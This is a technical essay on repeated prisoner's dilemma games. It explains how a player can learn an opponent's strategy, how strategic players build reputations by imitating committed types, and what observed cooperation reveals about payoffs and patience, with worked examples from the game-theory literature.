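The answer might be useful against other opponents. Suppose she will later play 20 rounds with each of several others, all of whom use the same strategy as this one. If the first opponent turns out to be an always-cooperator, she can defect throughout against the rest and gain 20 points from each. If the three strategies are equally likely, four later opponents are enough to make the first experiment worthwhile.

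Suppose both players in a 20-round game reason this way, and each gives the other a 90% chance of being an always-cooperator and a 5% chance each of using tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Each expects to gain about 13 points by probing, and delay would only reduce that gain, so both defect in round one. But all three strategies they considered open with cooperation, so each player has now seen a move to which it gave probability zero, and Bayes' rule does not determine what it should believe next. Sensible experimentation has led each player to make a move that the other's prior ruled out, as in Nachbar's matching pennies.

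### The opponent as a machine

The observer considered only three strategies, and without some such restriction she could never stop experimenting. A common restriction is to treat the opponent as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's current action, and the other player's action determines which state comes next. Always-cooperate needs one state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

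The machines for tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ in only one connection. If the other player cooperates while the machine is in its defecting state, tit-for-tat returns to the cooperating state and grim trigger stays in the defecting state. The observer can test that connection only by first putting the machine into its defecting state, so the experiment requires a defection.

In 1956 Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine with hidden workings by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs. The main limits can be shown using the observer's opponents as the machines. Suppose she has two candidate machines, with *m* and *n* states. She sorts all *m* + *n* states together into two groups, by whether they cooperate or defect. She then splits any group whose members would go to different groups after the same move by her, and repeats the process. Each repetition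 stands for one more move in the experiment. If a repetition splits nothing, no later one will either. She starts with two groups, so she can make at most *m* + *n* − 2 further splits before every state is alone. Therefore, if the two machines respond differently to any sequence of moves, some sequence of at most *m* + *n* − 2 moves will reveal the difference.

For tit-for-tat and grim trigger, the formula gives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 moves, and for always-cooperate and the three-state machine for tit-for-two-tats it gives 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. Both results agree with the table of separating histories. But without a limit on the number of states, no finite experiment can identify the opponent's machine with certainty. A machine with a counter could play tit-for-tat for a thousand rounds and then defect forever, and an experiment of 999 rounds would not distinguish it from tit-for-tat.

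The formula also doesn't account for the fact that the observer has only one opponent and can't reset it, whereas an engineer with several copies of a machine can test each from its starting state. Once grim trigger enters its defecting state, nothing the observer does will return it to the cooperating state, so she can't test any other moves there.

The computer scientists David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch turned these ideas into working programs in the 1990s. *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (1996) assumes that the opponent is a finite automaton and gives an algorithm for inferring the automaton from its responses, along with a way to find the best response to it. A program that always plays the best response to its current model has the same weakness as a player in a self-confirming equilibrium, since it may never try the move that would show the model to be wrong. *Exploration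 and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997) therefore adds deliberate exploration. In their experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model-based program did better than programs that don't adapt and better than reinforcement learners, which adjust their play according to the rewards they receive. Exploration improved its results significantly.

Exploring at random would be a poor policy against grim trigger. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, replace the single model with a probability distribution over several. Their program scores each action by its expected long-run contribution to both the payoff and knowledge of the opponent. The inequality in *a*, *t* and *g* is a small version of this calculation, in which the value of knowledge is the points it later brings in. They report that this lookahead beat other methods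 of exploration, again in the prisoner's dilemma. The benefit of exploring must depend on the opponents, though. In a population consisting mostly of grim-trigger players, the best policy would be to explore very little, and a program could find that policy only if its initial distribution gave grim trigger enough weight.

### Waiting for a mistake

An observer who does not want to defect on purpose could wait until she does so by accident, though a deliberate defection would produce the same information immediately. Suppose she means to cooperate every time but defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, and her opponent never errs. She will wait 100 rounds on average for her first mistake. She has a 60.5% chance of making no mistakes in 50 rounds, and if the game has 20 rounds left, her chance of making at least one is only 18%. She needs 299 rounds to have a 95% chance of at least one mistake.

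The wait is much longer if she needs to see a particular run of moves. She can tell tit-for-two-tats from always-cooperate only after two defections in a row, which take 10,100 rounds on average to occur if mistakes are independent. An opponent that punished only the third consecutive defection would go undetected for about a million rounds on average. Researchers who estimate strategies from recorded play also see too few defections to tell such strategies apart whenever the players they study nearly always cooperate.

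An observer who defects by accident loses as much as she would have by defecting deliberately at the same point in the game, and an opponent playing grim trigger punishes both alike. The accident's only advantage is that she doesn't have to decide to take the risk.

If the opponent also makes mistakes in 1% of rounds, its responses become only slightly less reliable. After the observer defects, tit-for-tat defects with probability 0.99 and always-cooperate with probability 0.01, so one defection in reply favours tit-for-tat by 99 to 1. The opponent's mistakes can also separate the two otherwise equivalent versions of grim trigger. After defecting by accident, the version that reacts to anybody's defection keeps defecting, while the version that reacts only to the other player's defections returns to cooperating.

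### How the opponent responds, and why

Suppose the observer probes, her opponent retaliates once and then forgives her, and its responses to further tests all fit tit-for-tat. If its strategy is one of those she considered, she can now predict how it will respond to any moves she makes while the game continues as before. She still can't tell whether it is committed to tit-for-tat or protecting a reputation.

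Even complete knowledge of a player's strategy would not show whether the player is committed to it. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that, for any plan in a finitely repeated game, one can describe an uncommitted player who maximises the sum of its payoffs and for whom that plan is the only reasonable one. This player is unsure of the stage-game payoffs and believes that its plan matters only against a few unlikely types of opponent. These beliefs are intricate, and the proof depends on players who don't know their own payoffs, so real opponents may seldom resemble this one. But an ordinary self-interested player creates the same difficulty. As long as the game is open-ended, more rounds follow each of the observer's probes, so a player protecting its reputation has good reason to respond as a committed one would.

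## Theory: committed players and players who build a reputation

A strategic player cares only about its own points. When it imitates a committed player by cooperating in the observer's game, it earns one point less in that round than it would by defecting. It will do this only if the observer's good opinion earns it more than that point in later rounds, so its choice depends heavily on how many rounds are left.

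### Three rounds with a possible tit-for-tat player

Suppose the observer and her opponent both know that they will play exactly three rounds. She believes that the opponent is committed to tit-for-tat with probability *q* and strategic with probability 1 − *q*. She herself cares only about points, and the opponent knows this.

In round three she defects, and so does a strategic opponent, because nothing follows. A strategic opponent also defects in round two, since she will defect in round three whatever it does. But she may have a reason to cooperate in round two. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate in reply, and she could then take 6 points by defecting in the last round. If both players cooperated in round one, this plan brings her 5 + 6 = 11 against tit-for-tat and 0 + 1 = 1 against a strategic opponent. Defecting in both rounds brings her 6 + 1 = 7 and 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperating in round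 two is therefore better if she still gives tit-for-tat a probability above 0.2. (The threshold is the same if she defected in round one.)

When *q* = 0.25, a strategic opponent does better by imitating tit-for-tat in round one. If it defects, it reveals its type, because tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, and it collects 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. If it cooperates, she can't tell which type she faces, so she cooperates again in round two and it collects 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. Both types therefore cooperate in round one, and she learns nothing from seeing cooperation.

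With *q* = 0.1, a strategic opponent can't imitate every time. If it did, her belief would stay at 0.1, she would defect in round two, and it would gain nothing by imitating. It can't defect every time either, because she would then take a cooperative opening as proof of commitment, and it would benefit from imitating. In equilibrium it imitates with probability 4/9. Her belief after a cooperative opening is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9) = 0.2, which leaves her indifferent between cooperating and defecting. She cooperates with probability 1/5, which leaves a strategic opponent indifferent between imitating and defecting.

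### Long games

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that in longer games even a very small *q* produces cooperation in all but a limited number of rounds. Their result holds in every sequential equilibrium, where each player's plan is optimal from each point onwards given their beliefs, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

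The argument compares the most a strategic opponent can gain by revealing that it is strategic with the least it can gain by imitating tit-for-tat. Payoffs are measured relative to mutual defection, which gives 1 point per round, so mutual cooperation is worth 4, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 and being exploited is worth −1. An opponent that departs from tit-for-tat gets at most 5 immediately and 0 afterwards, because both players then know it is strategic and defect until the end.

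An uncommitted opponent that keeps to tit-for-tat benefits from whatever the observer can secure for herself, because a tit-for-tat player never falls more than 6 points behind its partner. It regains the lost points before anyone can exploit it again. With *n* rounds left, the observer can cooperate until her opponent defects and then defect for good. That earns her 4*n* if the opponent is committed and at worst −1 if it isn't, so if she believes it is committed with probability *q*, she expects at least 4*qn* − 1. Kreps and colleagues also allow for games in which she has just defected, and conclude that imitating tit-for-tat is strictly better as long as *n* exceeds a limit, which is 2 + 3.5/*q* for these payoffs.

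With *q* = 0.1 the limit is 37 rounds, and with *q* = 0.01 it is 352. In a 100-round game with *q* = 0.1, a strategic opponent is therefore certain to play tit-for-tat in the first 63 rounds, and the observer's belief is still exactly 0.1 after round 63. The total number of rounds in which anyone defects also has a limit, which doesn't depend on the game's length. For these payoffs and *q* = 0.1 it is about 115, so a game of 1,000 rounds must contain at least about 885 rounds of mutual cooperation. Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose, so defection may be much rarer. Andreoni and Miller later tested the model directly in the laboratory (*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

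The last round distinguishes the types, since only a committed opponent might still cooperate, but by then the other player can no longer use the information.

Cooperation can survive even when a player knows that her opponent is strategic. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the opponent isn't sure that she knows. It keeps imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she keeps acting as if deceived, because both earn more that way. An observer couldn't infer her beliefs from her cooperation, just as she couldn't infer her opponent's type from its cooperation.

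### How much imitation hides

Between perfect imitation and none, the observer learns something from each round. Let *r* be the probability with which a strategic opponent cooperates in a round where a committed one certainly would. If her belief in commitment is μ and she sees cooperation, Bayes' rule changes it to

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)*r*).

The table starts from a belief of 0.1 and shows what she believes after an unbroken run of cooperation.

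| Strategic type's chance of cooperating in each round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The fifty cooperations are the same in every row. An observer who thinks that strategic players slip one time in ten ends up almost sure that the opponent is committed, while one who thinks they never slip keeps her probability of commitment at 0.1. Neither can check her value of *r* against this opponent's record, because a committed opponent would produce the same record.

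Cooperation is informative only to the extent that a strategic opponent might have defected. When *r* is one half, the observer has a 21 per cent chance of seeing three cooperations in a row, which would raise her belief in commitment from 0.1 to 0.47. Otherwise she sees a defection, and her belief falls to zero. Averaged over both outcomes, her belief is still 0.1, so she can expect to learn something from the three rounds without expecting them to favour commitment.

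### How often the observer can be surprised

Suppose the opponent keeps taking the committed action. Before each round the observer gives that action some probability *f*, which combines her belief in commitment with her guess about how often a strategic player imitates. When she then sees the action, Bayes' rule divides her belief in commitment by *f*. After *T* such rounds, the belief has become

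0.1 / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*_T).

Since no probability can exceed 1, the product of all her forecasts cannot fall below 0.1. She can therefore give the committed action a chance of one half or less in at most three rounds, because four such forecasts would bring the product to 0.0625 or lower. She can make at most 21 forecasts of 0.9 or less and at most 229 of 0.99 or less, however long the game lasts. In a game of 1,000 rounds, she is more than 99 per cent sure of the next move in at least 771 of them. A smaller prior raises these limits only slowly. With a prior of 0.001, the limit for forecasts of one half or less rises from three rounds to nine.

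The formula also shows how she can learn to predict play without learning the type. If every forecast is close to 1, the product is close to 1 and her belief in commitment stays near 0.1. That belief rises only when she sees the committed action after doubting that she would.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, turned a bound of this kind into a guarantee about the payoffs of a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents. The guarantee concerns the player's Stackelberg strategy, the fixed strategy it would most like to commit to. In a standard example, a firm sells to a new customer each round. The firm's payoff is listed first in each cell.

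| | Customer buys the premium product | Customer buys the basic product |
|---|---|---|
| Firm supplies high quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm supplies low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the firm prefers low quality whatever the customer buys. If customers know the firm is strategic and believe it has no reputation at stake, they buy the basic product and the firm gets 1. If it could commit to high quality, it would get 2. A customer buys the premium product if the chance of high quality is above one half. Suppose customers initially believe there is a 0.1 probability that the firm is one that always supplies high quality. A strategic firm that does the same will lose at most three premium sales. In the worst case, it loses the first three and its discounted average payoff is 2δ³, or 1.94 when δ is 0.99. The firm can always choose this strategy, so it gets at least that much in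 any Nash equilibrium.

However, a good payoff doesn't imply good behaviour. Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, worked out how often a patient strategic player can take the committed action, across all equilibria, when its opponents see its past actions. For this firm, their formula allows any frequency from one third to 1. Customers will buy the premium product if quality is high half the time, and the firm then averages 2.5. If it does this for two thirds of the game and earns 1 in the rest, it still averages 2 while supplying high quality only a third of the time. In some of these equilibria the firm reveals that it is strategic by supplying low quality in some round, and in others it never does. Knowing the payoffs exactly is therefore not enough to determine the value of *r* to use in Bayes' rule.

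The guarantee weakens if players don't move simultaneously. Fudenberg and Levine warn that some of the long-lived player's strategies may then be observationally equivalent. For example, a Responder in the ultimatum game can show that it refuses low offers only if somebody makes one. The guarantee also helps little in the observer's own game. As Weinstein and Yildiz note, the single action a prisoner's dilemma player would most like to commit to is defection, and the guarantee requires opponents who consider only the current round. The limit on surprises, by contrast, applies to any Bayesian observer and any committed plan, including tit-for-tat.

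### Noisy evidence and fading reputations

So far, all players have observed each other's actions exactly. Suppose instead that customers see only a review of the firm's last sale, which is good with probability 0.9 after high quality and 0.3 after low quality. Fudenberg and Levine showed in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) that the payoff guarantee still holds in settings like this if the observed outcomes statistically identify the long-lived player's strategy in the stage game. But the reputation no longer lasts. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2002) that if the long-lived player is strategic, its opponents will almost surely learn this eventually.

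The reason is easiest to see in equilibria where behaviour depends only on what customers believe about the firm's type. Suppose a strategic firm were certain to supply high quality in some round. Both types would then be equally likely to get a good review, so a bad review would not change customers' beliefs or harm the firm, and the strategic firm would cheat. In equilibrium it must therefore cheat with some probability in every round. This makes reviews informative, and after enough of them customers learn the firm's type.

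The general proof must cover equilibria in which customers react to a bad review even though it carries no information about the firm's type. It relies on customers' beliefs eventually converging, after which a single review hardly changes them. For example, suppose customers expect a strategic firm to supply high quality half the time, so that a bad review is four times as likely from a strategic firm as from a committed one. A bad review then lowers the probability they assign to commitment from 0.5 to 0.2, but from 0.999 only to 0.996. A firm with such a strong reputation can cheat once with almost no damage to it, but if the firm cheats many times, the reviews together reveal that it is strategic.

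When customers see quality directly, one lapse can destroy a firm's reputation. Fear of this can make a strategic firm keep quality high for ever, so its behaviour doesn't reveal that it is strategic. Cripps and colleagues point out that permanent reputations are easy to construct in this case. Noise in what customers observe removes the threat, so the firm's behaviour can reveal its type, even though noise usually makes inference harder.

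The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Every signal must be possible after every combination of actions, so that no single signal exposes the player.
- Opponents must be able to tell the player's actions apart from the long-run frequencies of the signals.
- The committed strategy must be one that a strategic player would eventually abandon if everybody knew its type. Where credible punishments would keep a strategic player to the same behaviour anyway, the theorem doesn't apply.
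- The player's type must stay fixed. Cripps and colleagues note that reputations can last if types change from time to time, as they might when a firm changes hands.

The observer sees her opponent's moves without error, so the theorem gives her no reason to expect that she will ever learn its type.

She also couldn't learn from it how long to wait if her observations were noisy. Li and Pei point out that the theorem doesn't establish how fast beliefs converge or what players do in the meantime. In the example of the firm and its reviews, the waiting time depends heavily on how often a strategic firm cheats. Suppose customers know this rate. At the average rate at which evidence accumulates, shifting the odds against commitment by a factor of 100 takes about 5 reviews if the firm cheats every time, about 270 if it cheats in one round out of ten, and about 23,400 if it cheats in one round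 out of a hundred. The theorem requires the firm to cheat often enough for customers to learn its type eventually, but this can take arbitrarily long if the rate starts low.

The payoff guarantee is compatible with the fading reputation because a patient firm's payoff, calculated at the start, depends mostly on the rounds before its reputation fades. Mailath and Samuelson call the lower bound on that payoff asymptotically irrelevant under imperfect monitoring. Someone who starts watching a relationship of unknown age doesn't know whether the reputation has already faded.

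### Replacing the committed player

These models all allow for a committed player, who follows a plan regardless of the incentives. Such players may not exist, which raises the question of whether players with unusual payoffs could serve the same role in the models.

Kreps and colleagues also considered replacing the possible tit-for-tat player with one who prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If each player assigns a small probability to the other having this preference, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both defect throughout. Even when the doubt is mutual, there are other equilibria without lasting cooperation, because a player who prefers mutual cooperation will still defect if they expect the other to defect. The possibility of a tit-for-tat player rules those equilibria out.

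Weinstein and Yildiz construct a better substitute, an uncommitted player whose only rationalisable plan is the committed player's plan. They call this player a twin. A plan is rationalisable if it remains after repeatedly deleting every plan that is not a best response to any belief about the plans that are left.

Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with the 1982 model and the same payoffs of 5, 6, 1 and 0. Suppose the observer gives a probability of 0.1 to an opponent committed to tit-for-tat. They replace this committed player with a twin and add some further types, whose total probability can be arbitrarily small, say about 0.001. The observer still gives 0.9 to an ordinary strategic opponent and 0.1 to one that will play tit-for-tat. Neither she nor a strategic opponent has a reason to act differently, so all the cooperation in the 1982 model survives.

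The twin has peculiar reasons for playing tit-for-tat. With these numbers, it is at least 98.9 per cent sure that it faces an ordinary observer, but it believes that its own payoff is then zero whatever anyone does. Its choice therefore depends entirely on the remaining one per cent or so, in which it faces one of the added types. It believes that such a partner will certainly reward it in the last round if it has kept to tit-for-tat until then, and that otherwise it has at best an even chance of that reward. It doesn't know at first which action will suit it best, but it treats its partner's moves as clues. By the last round, it believes that the action its partner has just played is the one that suits it, so it plays tit-for-tat to the end.

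If the observer cooperates in the second-last round, both the twin and the committed player cooperate in the last one, while an ordinary strategic opponent defects. The last round can therefore expose an ordinary opponent who has been imitating commitment, but it can't show whether a player who still cooperates is committed or the twin. Weinstein and Yildiz add that a researcher who collected the outcomes of many such games would have the same problem, because the two models can imply distributions of outcomes so close together that, given sampling noise, no data could rule out one without ruling out the other.

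Changing what the opponent knows might distinguish the twin from a committed player. If somebody convinced the twin that its payoffs were the ordinary ones, it would defect in the last round, whereas a committed player would play as before.

The construction needs large variations in payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz show that small variations have no effect if the stage game is dominance-solvable, meaning that repeatedly deleting actions that are never best leaves each player with only one. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game. In the observer's version, defection always beats cooperation by one point. If everybody knows, and knows that everybody knows, and so on, that each payoff is less than half a point from the figure in the table, defection is still better for every possible type in the last round. Working backward from there, players defect in every round, however long the game. By contrast,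 a tiny probability that a player is committed to tit-for-tat produces cooperation once the game is long enough.

Large variations can be plausible, like the cooperative taste in the earlier example, which is worth two points and so is well outside the half-point limit. The proof's reliance on players who don't know their own payoffs is harder to accept. Weinstein and Yildiz say that twins exist for some non-trivial plans even when each player knows its own payoffs, but that they don't know whether every plan has a twin in that case.

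### Reputations for acting at the right time

Observers may see what a player does without seeing what it was responding to. Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, describe a defender who wants a reputation for fighting only when attacked. Each round a new opponent decides whether to attack, and the defender gets a private, slightly unreliable signal of whether it was attacked. Later opponents learn whether the defender fought but not what signal it received. If it has fought half the time, they can't tell from the record whether it fights when it detects an attack, which would deter them, or fights at random, which wouldn't. The standard payoff guarantee is useless here because it has to allow for opponents who believe the defender fights at random.

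Luo and Wolitzky avoid this problem by asking which rule a strategic defender would prefer among those that make it fight equally often. Suppose the defender gets 1 for holding back after a quiet signal, *x* for fighting after one, *y* for holding back after an attack signal and 0 for fighting after one, with *x* and *y* between 0 and 1. Suppose also that it sees each signal once and fights in only one of the two rounds. It gets 1 + 0 = 1 if it fights after the attack signal, and *x* + *y* if it fights after the quiet signal. If *x* + *y* is below 1, a strategic defender that fights with a given frequency will prefer to fight after attack signals. Opponents can work this out, so the defender only needs a reputation for how often it fights. Luo and Wolitzky call such a strategy confound-defeating.

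If *x* + *y* is above 1, the defender prefers to fight at the wrong times, and its reputation adds almost nothing to its payoff. For example, if the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, *y* is 0.3 and *x* is 0.5, a patient enough defender is guaranteed a payoff of about 0.9 in every equilibrium, however small the prior probability of commitment. If *x* is 0.8 instead, its payoff falls towards 0.37 as that probability shrinks.

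In the favourable case, opponents learn the rule by combining the record with an assumption about motives, because they can't tell the two rules apart from the record alone. The argument also requires committed types to be statistically distinguishable, meaning that no two of them fight equally often. It would fail if there were a type committed to fighting at random half the time, since that type has no preferences from which opponents could infer its rule. Luo and Wolitzky extend their result to that case, but only if opponents initially think the deterrent type is much more likely than the types that produce the same record. The conclusion then depends on a prior that opponents can't correct from the record, as it did for Clifton's Proposer.

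### Observers with a wrong model of the evidence

The customers who read reviews knew exactly how likely a good review was at each level of quality. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) asks what happens if they are slightly wrong. In his example, which uses the same firm, high quality produces good reviews 90 per cent of the time. Customers know this about strategic firms but think a committed firm would get good reviews 91 per cent of the time. No firm can sustain 91 per cent, so a long record of 90 per cent looks more like a strategic firm's than a committed firm's.

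Vong proves that such errors can remove all the benefit of a reputation, even as the error shrinks to zero. With these review probabilities, a patient firm can get at most about 1.83 per round when customers know it is strategic. If customers correctly believe that it might be committed, it can get nearly 2 in every equilibrium. If they hold the mistaken view, it can again get at most about 1.83 in the limit.

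Vong's theorem first makes the firm extremely patient and only then lets the error shrink, and this order affects how much the result matters in practice. If a strategic firm always supplies high quality, as its customers expect, and the error is one percentage point, it takes about 7,800 reviews to shift the odds against commitment by a factor of 100. A firm with a discount factor of 0.99 gives almost no weight to anything that far ahead. Vong defends the order because the original guarantee is itself a claim about very patient players. That is fair, but the order still means that the smallest errors can hurt only the most patient firms.

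The direction of the error matters as well as its size. If customers think that a committed firm would get good reviews only 89 per cent of the time, a strategic firm can match that rate by supplying low quality in one round out of sixty. Its record is then what customers expect from a committed firm, and Vong shows that the firm keeps the benefit of its reputation.

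## Theory: what repeated play reveals about payoffs and patience

In the reputation models, the payoffs are known and the opponent's type is unknown. An observer may instead be willing to assume that her opponent is strategic and plays an equilibrium, but not know what each outcome is worth to it or how patient it is. She then can't tell whether it would keep cooperating if a last round were announced.

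### The folk theorem

Researchers usually assume a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response after every history, so nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out. This assumption rules out very little when players are patient. According to the folk theorem, almost any pair of average payoffs can then arise in such an equilibrium if the stage game can produce it and each player gets more than it could guarantee itself.

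In the observer's game, two players with a discount factor of 0.5 could cooperate in every round or defect in every round. They could also repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds, then the same player defects each time while the other cooperates. The exploited player averages about 3.3 points a round and accepts this because the alternative is permanent mutual defection at 1 point a round.

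Under the folk theorem, nearly any behaviour can be an equilibrium, so observed play might not rule out any payoffs. Abito (2015), in a draft of *How much can we identify from repeated games?*, calls it an open question whether researchers can still learn anything from data. Two players who always defect reveal nothing about their patience, because mutual defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Cooperation is more informative because a player who cooperates gives up a gain now, and future payoffs can only compensate for so much. Abito's idea was to use this limit to learn from the data.

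### What a complete list of best replies would reveal

Lee and Stewart (2016), in *Identification of payoffs in repeated games*, assume ideal data, in which the analyst knows a player's full best-response correspondence, meaning the player's best strategies against every strategy the other player might use. In a one-shot game, even this allows only limited inferences about payoffs. Lee and Stewart prove that in a repeated game it determines the payoffs completely, apart from the choice of zero and unit, if there are enough rounds, the players are patient enough and a further weak condition holds.

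In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best reply to either move, whether the partner's cooperation is worth five points to the player or five hundred. The player can't influence the partner's move, so its own choice doesn't reveal how much it values the partner's cooperation. In a repeated game, a player can give something up now to get cooperation later, and how much it will give up is evidence of how much it values that later cooperation.

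A two-round example without discounting, much simpler than the theorem, shows how this works. A player with the payoffs 5, 6, 1 and 0 knows that its partner will cooperate in round one. In round two, the partner will cooperate with probability *p* if the player cooperated in round one, and will defect if the player defected. The player will defect in round two whatever happens. By cooperating in round one, it loses 6 − 5 = 1 point but gains a chance *p* of 5 extra points in round two, so it cooperates if *p* is at least 0.2. If the partner is going to defect in round one instead, the player loses 1 − 0 = 1 point by cooperating, and again switches to cooperation at 0.2. An analyst who knew both switching points could set the mutual defection payoff to 1 and the temptation payoff to 6, then work out that the payoffs are 5 for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating with a partner who defects.

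She could learn the player's patience in the same way. With discounting, the first switch comes at 0.2/δ, or at 0.2/δ² if the partner delays the reward until round three. Switching points of 0.25 and 0.3125 would imply a δ of 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8. A player with δ below 0.2 would never cooperate for such a reward and so would have no switching point, which suggests why the theorem needs patient players.

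In practice, hardly anyone has data on an opponent's best replies to every strategy. Fifty rounds of cooperation show at most one best reply, and only what it does after the histories that occurred. The observer also does not know which strategy her opponent thought it was replying to. To get the remaining data, she would have to convince her opponent that she was using each of an enormous number of strategies in turn, and find out what it would do after every history.

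### Bounds from how often players cooperate

Abito and Chen (2021), in the published version of *How much can we identify from repeated games?*, ask much less of the data. Their researcher sees only how often each pair of actions occurs, and makes no assumption about which equilibrium the players have chosen. They illustrate the method with this prisoner's dilemma, in which both players have the same unknown α and the same δ:

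| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | α, α | −1, 2 |
| Player defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The value of mutual cooperation, α, lies between 0.5 and 2. Suppose both players cooperate after some history. Let *v*_C be the average payoff per round that a player expects afterwards if it cooperates now, and *v*_D the average if it defects. Putting the present and the future on the same per-round scale, cooperation is a best response if

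(1 − δ)α + δ*v*_C ≥ (1 − δ)2 + δ*v*_D.

The researcher cannot observe *v*_C or *v*_D, but she can bound both. A player can guarantee itself 0 by defecting, so *v*_D is at least 0. *v*_C is at most the highest average one player can get while the other averages at least 0. The players reach this maximum by mixing rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds in which the favoured player exploits the other. If a fraction *m* of rounds are mutual cooperation, the exploited player averages *m*α − (1 − *m*), which is 0 when *m* = 1/(1 + α). The favoured player then averages *m*α + 2(1 − *m*) = 3α/(1 + α).

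With δ = 0.5, the present and the future have equal weight, and the condition becomes

α + 3α/(1 + α) ≥ 2.

Multiplying by 1 + α and collecting terms gives α² + 2α − 2 ≥ 0, so α must be at least √3 − 1, or about 0.732. Abito and Chen therefore report a range from 0.732 to 2. The range is the same whether the players cooperate in 1 per cent of rounds or in all of them, because equilibrium theory doesn't predict how often players will choose one equilibrium over another. The researcher can use only the fact that cooperation occurred.

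### A tighter bound, and what an assumed strategy adds

Abito and Chen acknowledge that their range is not sharp, meaning it includes some values that the model and data together exclude. The range is too wide because it assumes each player can get the best conceivable future. At α = 0.732, each would need to average about 1.27 in later rounds, but the two can't both average more than 0.732. Szydłowski (2022), in *Empirical Framework for Two-Player Repeated Games with Random States*, warns that the best future for one player may not be feasible together with the best for the other.

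If both players always cooperate, the exact bound on α is easier to derive than the published one. A player who keeps cooperating averages α, while one who defects gets 2 now and at least 0 afterwards, an average of at least 2(1 − δ). So α ≥ 2(1 − δ), which is 1 when δ = 0.5. The bound is the same if the players cooperate only occasionally, provided they don't randomise. With δ = 0.5, each player will cooperate only if their average future payoff is at least 2 − α. Their average payoffs can add up to at most 2α, so α must again be at least 1.

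Grim trigger gives the same bound, because permanent defection is the harshest punishment available in this game. Although its bound of 1 differs from the published 0.732, assuming grim trigger adds no information about α, since the record already implied a bound of 1.

Assuming a milder strategy raises the lower bound on α. Suppose the researcher believes that players punish a defection with one round of mutual defection and then return to cooperating. Cooperating for two rounds is worth α + 0.5α, defecting and accepting the punishment is worth 2, and play after that is the same in both cases. So α must be at least 1.33. The players' record is still unbroken cooperation, and only her belief about a punishment that nobody has seen rules out values between 1 and 1.33.

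### Patience against payoffs

So far the researcher has known δ. If she doesn't, she can infer from unbroken cooperation only that the pair (δ, α) lies on or above the line α = 2(1 − δ).

| Discount factor | Published lower bound on α | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 (no restriction) | 0.80 |
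| 0.75 | no restriction | 0.50 (no restriction) |

Along the exact boundary, a player whose discount factor is 0.1 lower must value mutual cooperation 0.2 more. A player with δ = 0.1 and α = 1.8 is just willing to cooperate, and so is a more patient one with δ = 0.5 and α = 1. If the observer's own game is rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and temptation 2, mutual cooperation is worth 1.6, and the formula again gives a δ of at least 0.2. She got that bound on patience only because she took the payoffs as known.

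Observed play can reveal more about patience when one player exploits the other. Abito and Chen show that if one player ever cooperates while the other defects, δ must be at least one third, whatever α is. The exploited player loses 1 in that round and can average at most 2 afterward, so a very impatient player would have defected. This inference assumes that nobody makes mistakes or enjoys cooperating with a defector.

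Comparing players with different discount factors also helps, although less than it may appear. In Abito's draft, the temptation payoff is 10, mutual defection is worth 0, and mutual cooperation is worth α, which lies between 0 and 5. If the researcher knows that δ is 0.7 and that everyone uses grim trigger, she learns only that α is above 3. But suppose she observes many pairs with different known discount factors and finds that only those above 0.6 cooperate. Abito concludes that α is exactly 4. The cooperation does show that α is at least 4, since pairs just above 0.6 would not cooperate otherwise. But α could be higher, because the pairs below 0.6 might have been able to sustain cooperation and settled on mutual defection anyway.

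*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) studies a related problem in games where conditions change over time. There too, observed choices alone do not reveal payoffs. If the discount factor is known, the researcher can solve for the payoffs only if she has enough independent comparisons. She can get more comparisons from known side payments, changes in how opponents behave, or changes in how actions affect later conditions. The player's own payoffs and discount factor must stay the same throughout, or each comparison would concern a different game.

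### The explanation excluded at the start

The lower end of Abito and Chen's range comes from the data, but the upper end comes from the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, which requires α to be below 2. If α is 2 or more, cooperating is a best reply to cooperation in a single round, so the players need no incentive from future rounds and δ could be 0.

A strong enough taste for cooperating, like the one in the earlier example, would put α at 2 or more. A record of unbroken cooperation is consistent with such a taste, but the model excludes it because it allows only payoffs that make cooperation worthwhile for the sake of future rounds, not for its own sake.

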